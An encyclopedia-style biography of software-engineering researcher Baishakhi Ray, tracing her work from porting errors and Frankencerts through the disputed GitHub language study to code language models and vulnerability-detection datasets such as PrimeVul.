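# Baishakhi Ray: from empirical software engineering to language models for code

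## Education and doctoral research at the University of Texas at Austin

Baishakhi Ray is a computer scientist who works on the reliability and security of software. She received her doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2013, then was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Davis, and an assistant professor at the University of Virginia. She joined Columbia University in 2018, according to the university's *Baishakhi Ray Wins Most Impactful Paper At ICSME ’23*, and is now an associate professor of computer science there and heads the ARiSE Lab. Her early research dealt with programs that people wrote and copied by hand. Since about 2018 she has worked mainly on machine learning models that read, write and repair code.

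Ray earned two degrees in India, a BSc from Presidency College in 2001 and a BTech from Calcutta University in 2004. She received a master's from the University of Colorado, Boulder, in 2009, according to Columbia University's *CS Welcomes New Faculty*. Columbia's *Baishakhi Ray* lists her master's in computer science and her Texas doctorate in electrical and computer engineering. Her supervisor at Texas was Miryung Kim, a specialist in how software changes over time who has since moved to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). UCLA's *Miryung Kim* lists Ray among Kim's former doctoral students.

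At Texas, Ray worked with static analysis and differential testing. Static analysis means examining a program's text and structure for errors without running it. A compiler does a little of this when it warns that a variable has no value yet. In differential testing, a tester gives the same input to several programs that should produce the same output, and treats any difference as a possible bug. Ray's career has also involved code language models, which are trained on source code to predict its tokens, the words and symbols that code consists of. Programmers use these models to write, classify or repair programs.

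She also did some operating-systems research there. In 2011 she and four co-authors published PTask, a set of interfaces that let an operating system treat a graphics processor as a general computing resource. Ray's part was to move the encryption work of a Linux file system onto the graphics processor. This made reading a 200-megabyte file 17% faster and writing it 28% faster, according to the *Publications* list on her website.

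### Porting between forked projects

Ray's dissertation, *Analysis of cross-system porting and porting errors in software projects*, starts from the common practice of forking, in which programmers copy an existing project and modify the copy instead of designing a family of related products. Perhaps the best-known example is BSD, a family of operating systems whose members FreeBSD, NetBSD and OpenBSD grew out of the same code. After a fork, a bug in one project may well exist in the others, so programmers have to port the fix by copying the change and adapting it to each project.

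Developers can introduce mistakes when they adapt a copied fix. Suppose project A stores the size of a buffer in a variable called `limit`, and a developer prevents an overflow by adding the line `if (n > limit) n = limit;`. Project B, a fork, stores its buffer size in `cap` and uses `limit` for the number of people who may log in. A developer on project B copies the fix but changes only the first `limit`, writing `if (n > cap) n = limit;`. The compiler accepts the line because both names exist, but the program now cuts the data to the login limit instead of the buffer size. If `limit` is larger than `cap`, the buffer can still overflow.

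Conference slides by Ray, Kim and colleagues show a similar real case, in which a developer copied a change from a dialog for exporting memory into one for importing it. The copy still referred to the exporter, and a later commit corrected it.

To study such errors, Ray first needed a way to find ported changes, which developers seldom label. She presented her tool for this, REPERTOIRE, with Kim and Christopher Wiley in 2012. It takes the version histories of the forked projects and breaks each into patches, the sets of lines that change between one version and the next. It then compares patches across projects by the content of the edits and the operations that produced them, such as insertion or deletion. It checks the operations because similar text alone is weak evidence of porting. If one project added a line and another deleted a similar line, the change was not ported.

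REPERTOIRE identified ported edits with 94% precision and 84% recall, meaning that about one in seventeen of the edits it labelled as ported were not, and it missed about one in six of the edits that were.

Ray and Kim ran it over 18 years of BSD history. On average, more than 12,000 lines in each release came from a sibling project, and more than a quarter of the active developers took part in porting. Ported changes made up 11% to 16% of all code changes, and the rate did not necessarily fall over time, even as the three systems drifted apart. Some patches were slow to reach a sibling project. A slide on Ray's doctoral work in a later talk by McDonnell, Ray and Kim (2023), *Most Influential Paper Award from ICSME 2013*, traces one from a NetBSD release of December 2004 to an OpenBSD release of November 2008, a delay of 47 months.

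The same study found ported code less prone to defects, according to *Visual Exploration Support for Cross-Project Porting* (Gotimukul, 2014), a Texas master's thesis that built on REPERTOIRE's data. This is plausible, since a ported fix has usually had some use in another project first. The drawbacks that the dissertation stresses are the labour of porting and the dependence on individual developers to do it on time.

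### Five kinds of porting error, and SPA

*Detecting and Characterizing Semantic Inconsistencies in Ported Code*, a 2013 paper by Ray, Kim, and Suzette Person and Neha Rungta of NASA, examines the errors that do occur in porting. The team searched 18 years of FreeBSD commit messages and three years of Linux commit messages for words such as "copy" or "paste" together with words such as "bug" or "fix". For each repair, they used the version-control system to find the earlier patch that had introduced the faulty lines. They then used REPERTOIRE to find older patches that could have served as the template, and a person chose among them. They found 113 errors in FreeBSD and 182 in Linux.

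| Kind of error | Example | FreeBSD | Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent renaming | A developer changes a buffer's name in three places and misses the others | 48% | 41% |
| Inconsistent data flow | The copy reads a variable that only the original code had set | 28% | 14% |
| Redundant operations | The copy repeats a memory operation that the function already performs | 12% | 26% |
| Inconsistent control flow | A "skip to the next round" command applies to the wrong loop, because the original had two loops and the new place has one | 8% | 13% |
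| Other | A copied comment describes the old code | 25% | 14% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one mistake can belong to several kinds. The sample has two limits, both acknowledged in the paper: it contains only errors that developers described as copying mistakes, and all of them came from copying code within a single project. Applying the results to errors between forks, the dissertation's larger theme, is therefore an extrapolation.

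Ray built a static analysis called SPA ("semantic porting analysis") on these categories. It takes two patches, the original and the copy, and lists the statements that each inserted, deleted, moved or updated. It then pairs up the statements that match across the two patches. Paired statements must have the same grammatical type and nearly the same text, with a similarity threshold of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

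SPA next follows control and data dependencies outwards from the copied statements, in the original and in the copy, and compares the results. A statement is control dependent on another if the other decides whether it runs, as an `if` condition does for the lines inside it. It is data dependent on another if it uses a value that the other has set. SPA classifies a control dependency with no counterpart on the other side as inconsistent control flow, and an unmatched data dependency as inconsistent data flow. It classifies two identical statements under the same condition as redundant.

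To check renaming, SPA keeps a table of which name in the original corresponds to which name in the copy, and reports any name that corresponds to two others. In the invented example above, `limit` corresponds to `cap` in the test and to `limit` in the assignment, so SPA flags the line.

Earlier tools judged the context of a copy by the code next to it. SPA follows dependences, which removes some of their false alarms. For example, if a variable starts with different values in the two places, but both reset it to 5 before the copied line uses it, the initial difference doesn't affect behaviour, and SPA correctly reports nothing.

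On 60 copied changes from Eclipse CDT, a programming environment for C and C++, SPA raised 43 alarms, of which 28 were correct, and missed three real inconsistencies. Its precision was therefore 65% and its recall 90%, compared with 48% and 87% for an older tool by Jiang and colleagues. On 42 examples from Mozilla, SPA's precision was 73.5%, against 59.5% for a tool called DejaVu. The Mozilla comparison is weaker because it included only examples that DejaVu had already flagged, so recall could be measured only on Eclipse.

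A developer using SPA would still have had to dismiss between a quarter and a third of its alarms. Some of these came from harmless rewriting, such as turning one type of loop into an equivalent one. Ray and colleagues also point out that not every true inconsistency is a bug. But SPA did flag two errors that had lasted a long time. In one, a FreeBSD network driver released one buffer twice and never released another, and developers took 432 days to find and fix the error. The other, a forgotten renaming in a Linux driver, took 974 days.

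Ray later added a second stage, SPA++, to sort the alarms. It compares how the original and the copy behave and generates test inputs that reach the suspect lines. For both tasks it uses symbolic execution, which explores a program's possible paths with symbols in place of actual input values.

### The Android study

Phone apps, like forks, must keep up with changes made to other software. An app calls the operating system through an application programming interface, or API, the set of functions that the system offers to outside programs. When Google changes Android's API, app developers have to update their apps. In 2013 Tyler McDonnell, then a final-year undergraduate, worked with Ray and Kim to study how fast developers did so.

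The team compared the record of changes to Android's API from version 3 to version 15 with the code history of ten open-source apps on GitHub. About a quarter of all references to functions and data fields in the apps pointed to Android. For each of these references, the team compared when a developer wrote it with the date of the latest change to that part of the API. If a newer version already existed, the reference was out of date, and its lag was the time since the newer version's release.

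Android's API averaged 115 updates a month. Across the apps, 28% of references were out of date, with a median lag of 16 months. The share of outdated references ranged from 3% in one app to 72% in another. Developers eventually upgraded only 22% of them, after a median delay of 14 months.

The developers had reason to be cautious about adopting new APIs. In seven of the eight apps for which McDonnell and colleagues give figures, bugs in a file correlated more strongly with edits that adapted it to a new API than with other edits. In one remote-control app, the correlation was 0.62 for API edits and 0.33 for other edits.

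Ray's publication list summarizes the study as showing that developers hesitate to adopt fast-changing APIs. But the parts of Android that changed most often were also the parts that apps used most (the correlation between use and the interval between updates was −0.47), even though developers were slow to adopt the new versions. The team noted that their method did not account for apps that support several Android versions at once, so some of the lag may be deliberate. The link between API changes and bugs is a correlation, and difficult files may attract both.

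The paper appeared at the 2013 International Conference on Software Maintenance. In 2023 the conference, by then renamed ICSME, gave it the Most Influential Paper Award at its meeting in Bogotá.

### Frankencerts

SPA checks a copied change against its original. Ray's best-known security paper from her Texas years compares running programs. She wrote it with Chad Brubaker, Suman Jana, Sarfraz Khurshid and Vitaly Shmatikov, and it appeared at the 2014 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

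Its subject is SSL/TLS, the protocol that secures connections on the internet. When a browser contacts a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file that identifies the server. A software library on the user's side checks the certificate. If the library accepts a bad one, an attacker can pose as the bank and read the traffic. Libraries that do this check include OpenSSL, GnuTLS and NSS. Different people wrote them, but they should all accept and reject the same certificates.

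The team randomly altered parts of real certificates to produce millions of synthetic ones, the "frankencerts" of the title. Many contained combinations of extensions and constraints that a tester would be unlikely to think of. The team then tested each certificate on the different libraries and recorded which ones accepted it. Any disagreement between libraries was a discrepancy to investigate.

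Comparing the libraries solves a problem that random testing usually has. Strange inputs are easy to generate, but a test also needs the right answer, and nobody has written one down for a certificate stitched together at random. To compute it, the team would have needed a program that applies the certificate rules without error, which is what the libraries themselves were meant to be. Differential testing works without a known answer. If five libraries reject an expired synthetic certificate and a sixth accepts it, the tester knows, without consulting a specification, that at least one of them is wrong.

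The tester does not know which library is wrong. The majority can be mistaken, so a person still has to read the rules for the cases where the libraries disagree. If every library makes the same mistake, they agree and the test misses it.

The team found 208 discrepancies between popular libraries, many of them caused by serious security vulnerabilities. A single faulty check can cause more than one discrepancy. The paper won an award at the symposium. Ray's *Publications* page calls it Best Practical Paper, while her Columbia University profile lists it as Best Paper.

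## Studies of GitHub projects at UC Davis and software testing at Virginia

After her doctorate, Ray worked with Prem Devanbu and Vladimir Filkov as a postdoctoral researcher in the DECAL lab at UC Davis. The lab announced that she would join the University of Virginia as an assistant professor of computer science in the fall of 2015.

After examining a few projects in depth at Texas, she looked for patterns across many projects at Davis, using GitHub, a website that hosts the code and change histories of millions of projects. Her *Publications* page summarizes two such studies from 2015. One found significantly fewer defects in functions containing assertions, which are lines that check whether something the programmer assumes is true. The other combined a survey with data on more than two million projects and found that teams with a wider mix of genders and lengths of experience were more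 productive.

Both findings are correlations and may not be causal. For instance, careful programmers may write more assertions and also make fewer mistakes. The most disputed study of Ray's career has the same problem.

### Programming languages and code quality

Programmers have long argued about whether some languages lead to fewer bugs. Much of the argument concerns types, the kinds of value (such as numbers or text) that a program handles. A statically typed language such as Java checks types before the program runs, and a dynamically typed one such as Python checks them during execution. Languages also differ in how strictly they treat mismatched types. If a programmer adds the number 2 to the text "5", JavaScript produces "52", while Python reports an error.

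In *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github* (2014), Ray, Posnett and colleagues looked for evidence in the history of real projects. For each of 17 languages, they took the 50 projects with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and dropped those with fewer than 28 commits (recorded changes). This left 729 projects, with about 1.5 million commits by 29,000 people. The revised journal version, *A large-scale study of programming languages and code quality in GitHub* (2017), covers 728 projects.

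To count bugs, the team searched each commit message for nine words, including "error", "bug", "fix" and "issue". They treated any commit with a match as a bug fix. About 566,000 commits matched, more than a third of the total.

Large, old and busy projects naturally have more bug fixes, so the team used a regression to separate these influences from that of the language. They chose negative binomial regression, which suits counts that vary widely. Each row of data was one language in one project, and the model had this form:

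log(expected bug fixes) = constant + a·log(commits) + b·log(age) + c·log(size) + d·log(developers) + language coefficient

The language coefficient measures how far a language departs from the average when the four controls stay the same. The coefficient for C++ was 0.23, so if a project in an average language had four bug-fixing commits, the same project in C++ would be expected to have 4 × e^0.23, or about five. Haskell's coefficient was −0.23, which gives about 3.2.

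Six of the 17 languages had more bug fixes than average and five had fewer, by statistically significant amounts. Functional languages, such as Haskell and Clojure, did somewhat better as a group than procedural ones such as C.

The abstract describes the effect of language design as "significant, but modest". The number of commits accounted for 96% of the variation that the model measured, and language for less than 1%. The abstract notes that even this small effect might come from the people involved, since certain personalities may prefer functional, statically typed languages.

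### The dispute over the language study

In late 2017 a group of programming-language researchers and a statistician asked Ray for the data, and she sent it with part of the code. In *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019) first repeated the original analysis on the same data. They found ten significant languages instead of eleven, a near match. They could not repeat the parts on application areas and types of bug because that code was missing.

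They then looked at the data itself and found several faults:

- The study identified languages by file extension, but `.ts` is the extension both of TypeScript code and of some files that hold translated text. Only 16 of the 41 projects labelled as TypeScript contained any. The 2014 paper's top three "TypeScript" projects were bitcoin, litecoin and qBittorrent, none of which is a TypeScript program.
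- Some projects were copies of others, including 18 related to bitcoin, so 27,450 commits appeared more than once.
- V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's browser, is written mostly in C++. The dataset held 2,907 of its JavaScript commits, largely tests, and almost none of its C++. Bugs in the C++ code could therefore count against JavaScript.
- About 106,000 commits were missing, among them 80% of those in Perl.

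The keyword search for bug fixes was a more general problem. Berger and colleagues had ten professional developers judge 400 commits, with three looking at each. By majority vote, 36% of the commits the study had labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and 11% of the others were bug fixes it had missed. The search matched parts of words, so it counted a commit about "infix" operators as a "fix".

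Their main statistical objection was that the study had tested many languages at once without adjusting for it. At the usual cut-off of 0.05, a language that makes no difference still has a 5% chance of looking significant. Over 16 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^16, or 56%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this chance by dividing the cut-off by the number of tests. A less strict method controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported.

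The critics also rebuilt the dataset 100,000 times to allow for the wrong labels, each time drawing projects at random and changing labels at the error rates that the developers' votes implied. Only four languages remained statistically significant. The table shows the coefficients for the original eleven, with asterisks marking significance.

| Language | 2014 study | 2017 version | 2019 reanalysis |
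|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 0.23* | 0.18* | 0.16* |
| Objective-C | 0.18* | 0.15* | 0.10 |
| C | 0.15* | 0.11* | 0.08 |
| PHP | 0.15* | 0.10* | 0.07 |
| Python | 0.10* | 0.08* | 0.06 |
| JavaScript | 0.06* | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Ruby | −0.15* | −0.13* | −0.08* |
| Haskell | −0.23* | −0.26* | −0.12* |
| Scala | −0.28* | −0.24* | −0.13 |
| Clojure | −0.29* | −0.30* | −0.15* |
| TypeScript | −0.43* | 0.15 | removed |

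Even the remaining differences between languages matter little for a single project. When the critics compared C++ and Clojure, the two extremes, the model's predicted ranges of bug fixes for future projects overlapped substantially.

Ray, Devanbu and Filkov (2019) replied in *Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* that the critics had largely confirmed their work. Ray's group had corrected the TypeScript error themselves, and the 2017 version reported nine significant languages, not eleven. Under the false-discovery correction, the critics' figures agreed with seven of those nine. PHP and Python narrowly missed significance, with p-values of 0.075 against a cut-off of 0.05. The rebuttal called the Bonferroni correction too conservative and said that both groups had concluded that the effects are small and may not exist.

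The critics, Berger, Maj and colleagues, replied in November 2019 with *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²*, in which they sorted their 20 objections by whether Ray's side had accepted, challenged or ignored them. They said that the choice of correction affected only one language, Ruby. This is true at their cut-off of 0.01. At 0.05, which the original study had accepted, the milder correction also keeps C and Objective-C, while Bonferroni does not. So part of the gap between seven languages and four comes from which conventional cut-off is used.

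The critics have the better case on the labels. Ray and colleagues had re-examined 12 of the commits that the critics' developers rejected, and judged ten to be real bug fixes. The critics then checked all 71 rejected commits, out of 197, and disagreed with their developers on only six, which still leaves about a third of the 197 labels wrong. The reply also cited a precision of 84% for the original method, but this figure measures how well a program sorted bug fixes into types, such as memory or security errors, after the keyword search had selected them.

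The 36% is uncertain because it comes from 20 projects whose rates ranged from 10% to 80%. The critics' correction assumed that errors were spread fairly evenly.

Both sides accept that the 2014 paper misidentified TypeScript, that the data contained duplicates and that commits were missing. They disagree about how much the duplicates and missing commits matter. Ray and colleagues noted that duplicates made up less than 2% of the data, and the critics responded that the share was 9% for C++ commits and nearly 15% for Scala commits. In their reply, Ray and colleagues did not contest that the study had ignored C++ files with extensions other than `.cpp`. The two sides still dispute the error rate of the labels, the grouping of languages into classes and the choice of statistical correction.

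The two sides also disagreed about who was responsible for how people read the study. The critics counted 26 papers that cited its results as showing that languages cause more or fewer bugs, and four that described only a correlation. Ray's side said that they had written about associations throughout and were not responsible for other people's readings. But the 2017 version contains sentences such as "functional languages are better than procedural languages", which invite a causal reading.

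A third group, Furia, Torkar and Feldt, later analysed the 2014 data independently in *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2021). They used Bayesian statistics, which assign probabilities to a range of plausible values for each quantity. Their best model allowed bugginess to vary between projects, and the effects of size, age and activity to vary between languages. It predicted bug counts much better than a simpler model like those in the earlier papers.

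In this model, the plausible range for each language's own coefficient included zero, except for TypeScript, whose data was unreliable. The ranking of the languages also depended on the project. C++ was one of the two most bug-prone languages in most simulated projects but did comparatively well in the largest. The model still allowed narrower comparisons. For a two-year project with 30 developers, for example, it predicted more bugs in Python than in Ruby.

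Furia and colleagues concluded that this data gives no simple, general answer to whether some languages are more prone to defects. They kept the original bug-fix labels, so their analysis doesn't settle the argument about those labels. But it suggests that differences between projects matter more than the dispute over four or seven languages would imply, so the 2014 ranking is a poor basis for choosing a language.

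### The "naturalness" of buggy code

The language study relied on what developers wrote about their changes, but in "On the 'Naturalness' of Buggy Code", published in 2016 with Devanbu and others, Ray looked for signs of bugs in the code itself. The paper was her first major use of a language model of code, and the model was much simpler than the neural ones she later worked on at Columbia.

Code is repetitive. After `for (int i = 0; i < n;` a programmer will very probably write `i++`. A language model learns such patterns and gives each possible next token a probability. If the token that actually appears had probability p, its surprise is −log₂(p) bits, so less probable tokens are more surprising.

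If the model gives the three tokens in a line probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The line's entropy is the average, (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2 bits per token. A line with an entropy of 5 bits per token would be much more unusual for this model.

Ray and her co-authors tested whether unusual code is more likely to be wrong. They collected about 7,139 bug-fix commits from ten Java projects and compared the code before and after each fix. According to the abstract on her *Publications* page, buggy code tended to have higher entropy and to become less entropic when developers fixed the bugs.

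This could help a reviewer who has time to read only part of a program. A reviewer working down the team's list of files, ranked by average entropy, would find bugs about as efficiently as with popular defect prediction methods. The team also ranked single lines, and reading the most surprising ones was about as efficient as following warnings from PMD and FindBugs, two static analysis tools for Java.

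The two approaches could also be combined. PMD and FindBugs apply rules about known kinds of mistake, while entropy needs no such rules. The team found that reviewers would catch more bugs with the same effort if they used entropy to decide which of the tools' warnings to read first.

High entropy is only a hint that a line is faulty, however, because the model doesn't account for what the program is supposed to do. It may assign high entropy to a correct but original algorithm and low entropy to a faulty line that resembles thousands of correct ones.

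### Error handling and DeepTest

At Virginia, Ray worked on bugs in the code that handles failures, which ordinary testing often misses. Many languages have a built-in mechanism that interrupts a program when an operation fails, but C does not. A C function usually reports failure through its return value, and the programmer who calls it has to check that value.

Suppose a function `verify` returns 1 for a valid certificate, 0 for an invalid one and −1 if it runs out of memory. A programmer writes `if (verify(cert) == 0) reject();`. This line works in every normal test, but it doesn't reject the certificate when `verify` returns −1, so an attacker may get in. Testers seldom see this because memory rarely runs out.

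To find such a bug automatically, a tool needs an error specification, which lists the return values that mean failure, here 0 and −1. The tool can then check what the program does with each of these values after every call to `verify`. Ray, Suman Jana (a co-author of the Frankencerts paper) and two others took this approach in "Automatically Detecting Error Handling Bugs using Error Specifications", presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2016.

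Someone still has to supply the specifications, and a large C program may call hundreds of functions. In a companion paper from the same year, Yuan Jochen Kang, Ray and Jana presented APEx, a tool that infers the specifications automatically.

Ray and her doctoral student Yuchi Tian extended this work from finding the bugs to fixing them. Their paper "Automatically Diagnosing and Repairing Error Handling Bugs in C" won an ACM distinguished paper award at the 2017 Symposium on the Foundations of Software Engineering (FSE). Ray won another that year at the conference on Mining Software Repositories (MSR) for "Some from Here, Some from There", a study she wrote with Mohammad Gharehyazie and Filkov on code reuse across GitHub projects. Columbia University lists both as best paper awards.

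Tian, Ray and others also built DeepTest, which they presented in 2018. It tests neural networks that take a camera image and produce a steering angle for a car. These networks are trained on many examples, so a tester can't check a line of code against a rule about when to turn left. There also isn't a single correct angle for every image.

DeepTest gets around this by changing the image in ways that should not affect the driving. If a network steers 5 degrees to the left on a clear road, it should do nearly the same when the picture of that road is darker or slightly blurred. If it steers 20 degrees to the right instead, at least one of the outputs is wrong. DeepTest thus compares one program's outputs on several versions of an input, whereas Frankencerts compared several programs on the same input.

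The tester must decide how much the angle may change, since a small correction can be harmless. As with Frankencerts, the test does not detect a mistake that all the answers share. After her move to New York, Ray received a grant from Columbia University to create an end-to-end testing framework for self-driving cars.

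## Language models for code at Columbia

Ray joined Columbia in 2018 as an assistant professor. Some of her first work there built on DeepTest and dealt with bias in image recognition. Columbia University gives the example of a model that labels a picture of a man and a baby as a woman and child. In her early grants, she also proposed work on ordinary software. Programs follow many unwritten rules, such as which return values of a function mean failure. At Virginia she had helped build a tool that inferred rules of this one kind. At Columbia she proposed to train machine learning models on existing code to learn such rules in general, then use the models to find and fix bugs.

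Several early-career awards supported or recognised this work. The ARiSE Lab lists a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for junior faculty, and an IBM Faculty Award, both from 2019. The IBM award funded research with Jim Laredo and Alessandro Morari of IBM on representing source code so that a model can tell vulnerable code from safe code. A 2020 VMware Early Career Faculty Award funded the plan to learn unwritten rules. Ray has also received the Rising Star Award from TCSE, the software engineering community of the IEEE Computer Society.

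### PLBART

A model that fixes bugs needs many examples of bugs with their fixes. These are scarce, but unlabelled code is plentiful. Researchers therefore often train a model in two stages. In pre-training, it learns general patterns from unlabelled code, and in fine-tuning, it learns one task from a smaller set of examples.

*Unified Pre-training for Program Understanding and Generation* (Ahmad, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) introduced PLBART, a model of this type. Saikat Chakraborty was in Ray's group, while Wasi Ahmad and Kai-Wei Chang were at UCLA. Ray and these three wrote four papers together between 2020 and 2023, one of them with a fifth author.

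In pre-training, the team damaged a piece of code or text and trained PLBART to output the undamaged original. They damaged it in three ways. Take the line `return x + y + z`:

- Masking replaces single tokens with a placeholder, as in `return x _ y + _`.
- Deletion removes tokens without a trace, as in `return x y + z`, so the model must also work out where something is missing.
- Infilling replaces a whole run of tokens with one placeholder, as in `return _`, so the model must also work out how much is missing.

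Training adjusts the model to maximise the sum of log P(x | f(x)) over all examples, where x is the original and f(x) is the damaged version. A model that has learned how a function's name relates to its contents can more easily restore the line above inside a function called `addThreeNumbers`.

The team trained the model on 470 million Java functions, 210 million Python functions and 47 million English posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, then fine-tuned it for each task. The table compares it with the strongest competing model they reported.

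| Task | Measure | Strongest rival | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising code in English | Overlap with a human summary (BLEU) | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| Writing Java from a description | Similarity in text and structure (CodeBLEU) | 36.0 | 38.5 |
| Translating Java into C# | Exact matches | 59.4% | 64.6% |
| Fixing short Java functions | Exact matches | 17.3% | 19.2% |
| Fixing medium-length Java functions | Exact matches | 9.1% | 9.0% |
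| Detecting vulnerable C and C++ functions | Accuracy | 62.1% | 63.2% |

PLBART's clearest gain was in translation. Exact matching can underrate a model, because a function can have many correct versions. In one case, PLBART put the final `return` inside an `else` block and the reference solution did not. The two functions behave identically, but exact matching counted PLBART's as a miss.

Pre-training on Java and Python helped PLBART with some other languages, but not all. It summarised Ruby code about 16% better than CodeBERT, an earlier model, although it had seen no Ruby in pre-training. On PHP it did worse than both CodeBERT and a model pre-trained only on English. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that PHP's syntax differs too much from that of Java and Python. In their own results, PLBART beat every rival at writing Java only when fine-tuned on 50,000 examples, although they write that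 10,000 were enough. With 10,000, it scored 33.3, against 36.0 for the best rival.

The gain in vulnerability detection was about one percentage point. About 45% of the functions in the dataset were labeled vulnerable, so a program that labeled every function safe would have been right about 55% of the time.

### TRACED and SemCoder

PLBART learned only from the text of programs, but many bugs show up only when a program runs. Ray worked with Yangruibo Ding, then her doctoral student, and Gail Kaiser, a colleague at Columbia, on two models that also learn from how programs behave when they run.

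In *TRACED*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) used execution traces, which record what a program does when it runs, such as the lines executed and the values of variables. The team took C programs submitted to online programming contests and ran them line by line in a debugger, logging every variable after each line. If a line ran many times in a loop, they kept only the last values. This gave them 121,319 traces from 1,805 contest problems.

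Exact values turned out to be poor training material. A variable that the programmer forgot to set, for example, may hold an arbitrary value such as 32,767. The team therefore sorted values into 30 categories. A whole number from 1 to 10,000 is "positive regular", and anything larger is "positive large". In a program that computes the factorial of 4, the result variable ends at 24, so it is labeled "positive regular". A line that handles negative inputs doesn't run, so its variables get a label for unexecuted code.

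During pre-training, the model received the program and its input, but not the trace. It had to restore hidden tokens and predict each variable's category and whether its line would run. The finished model could estimate a program's behaviour without running it.

On problems kept out of training, TRACED correctly predicted the full execution path for 71.6% of runs, compared with 63.7% for UniXcoder, the text-trained model it started from. Some of this gain came from training on more contest code, since a version trained on that code without traces reached 65.6%. The traces account for about six of the eight points. TRACED predicted every variable's category correctly in 49.2% of runs, compared with 39.3% for UniXcoder and 43.0% for the version without traces, so the traces again added about six points.

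The benefit for finding vulnerabilities was smaller, between 0.6 and 3 points over UniXcoder on three datasets. One possible reason is that Ding and colleagues traced only runs that ended normally. The traces therefore included no crashes, which is a drawback when training a model to find bugs.

In *SemCoder*, Ding, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) presented a model of the same name that learned from English explanations instead of raw traces. One of their examples is a Python function that takes a list of numbers and returns the positions of its distinct values, from the smallest value to the largest. Python counts positions from 0, so for the list [10.5, 8.2, 10.5, 7.1, 8.2] the function returns [3, 1, 0].

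A forward explanation starts from the input and describes step by step how the variables change until the function returns. A backward explanation starts from the output, [3, 1, 0], and works back to an input that could have produced it. Many lists could, so the explanation first gives the condition they share: the number at position 3 must be smaller than the one at position 1, which must be smaller than the one at position 0. It then gives one list that meets this condition.

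The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write the explanations, then ran the code to check each one and threw out those with the wrong answer. To test whether a model learns more from explanations than from traces, they trained the same 6.7-billion-parameter base model on different descriptions of the same programs.

| Training material | Predicting the input | Predicting the output | Predicting the output, second test |
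|---|---|---|---|
| None (examples in the prompt only) | 39.5% | 41.2% | 36.1% |
| Step-by-step traces | 48.8% | 50.6% | 39.9% |
| Shortened traces | 52.1% | 55.6% | 35.9% |
| Explanations | 61.8% | 63.5% | 58.5% |

This result is surprising because the traces were always correct, while some explanations had faulty steps that got through because only the final answer was checked. Ding and colleagues think the explanations worked better because they leave out irrelevant values and give reasons for each change. Another possibility is that the smaller model picked up some of GPT-4o-mini's ability from its writing, which a debugger's output could not pass on. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two causes.

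The effect on writing code is less clear. SemCoder solved 73.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a common programming test, when trained only on the team's own data, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo solved 76.8%. Another version of SemCoder solved 79.3%, but it was also trained on data from other sources.

### "Are We There Yet?"

Ray's group was also testing whether models could detect vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker could exploit. By 2020 several research teams had reported detectors with accuracy of up to 95%. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection: Are We There Yet?*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) tried four of these detectors on code from real projects, including the Chromium browser and Debian's version of the Linux kernel.

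The detectors' performance fell by about 73% on average when the team used them without retraining, and by about 54% when the team retrained them on the real code. For example, VulDeePecker's creators had reported a precision of 86.9%. On the real code its precision was 11.1%, so about eight of every nine alarms were false. Retraining raised it only to 17.7%.

The team traced the problem largely to the data. Some earlier datasets consisted of short textbook examples of flaws, much simpler than those in real software. Up to 68% of the examples in a dataset were duplicates, so a detector could score well by memorizing code from its training. Many datasets also contained far too many vulnerable functions. The team found that the detectors relied on features unrelated to security, such as particular variable names.

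Chakraborty, Ray and their co-authors then built their own detector, ReVeal, which represents a function as a graph that connects related statements. Suppose a loop moves a pointer and a line much further down frees the memory at that pointer, which is an error if the pointer no longer marks the start of the block. The graph links these two statements directly, even though they are far apart in the text. The team also balanced the training data by removing safe examples and generating artificial vulnerable ones. ReVeal improved on the best earlier detector's precision by up to 34% and its recall by up to 128%, in relative terms. The journal version appeared in 2022, and Ray's *Publications* page records a runner-up best paper award for it.

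But the new dataset had a weakness too. Chakraborty and colleagues labelled a function as vulnerable if a security patch had changed it, but developers often change harmless functions in the same patch. If they add a parameter to a faulty function, for instance, they must also edit every function that calls it, and the rule labels all of those as vulnerable.

### PrimeVul

Ding and Ray returned to this problem in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024), written with researchers from the University of Maryland, the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere, and published at a conference in 2025. They examined the labels in several popular datasets. An earlier manual check that they cite found that only 25% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, one of the most widely used datasets, actually were. Their own check of another dataset,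 Devign, found 24%. PLBART and TRACED were both tested for vulnerability detection on Devign, so their small gains there are weak evidence that either model can find flaws.

The team built a replacement, PrimeVul, which consists of C and C++ functions from four existing collections. It differs from those collections in four main ways:

- The team removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in the test data also appeared in the training data.
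- They labelled a function as vulnerable only if it was the sole function that a security patch changed, or if the US National Vulnerability Database pointed to it. In samples of 50, these two rules were right 86% and 92% of the time.
- They sorted the code by date. Models trained on the oldest 80% and took the test on the newest 10%, as a real tool must learn from past flaws to find later ones.
- They matched 5,480 vulnerable functions with their repaired versions, at least 80% identical in text.

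PrimeVul contains 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. Accuracy is a poor measure when so few functions are vulnerable, since a program that calls everything safe would be right about 97% of the time on the test data. Researchers often use the F1 score instead, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The table gives the results for StarCoder2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters.

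| Training data | Test data | F1 | Flaws missed at the 0.5% limit | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 96.8% | 0.9% |
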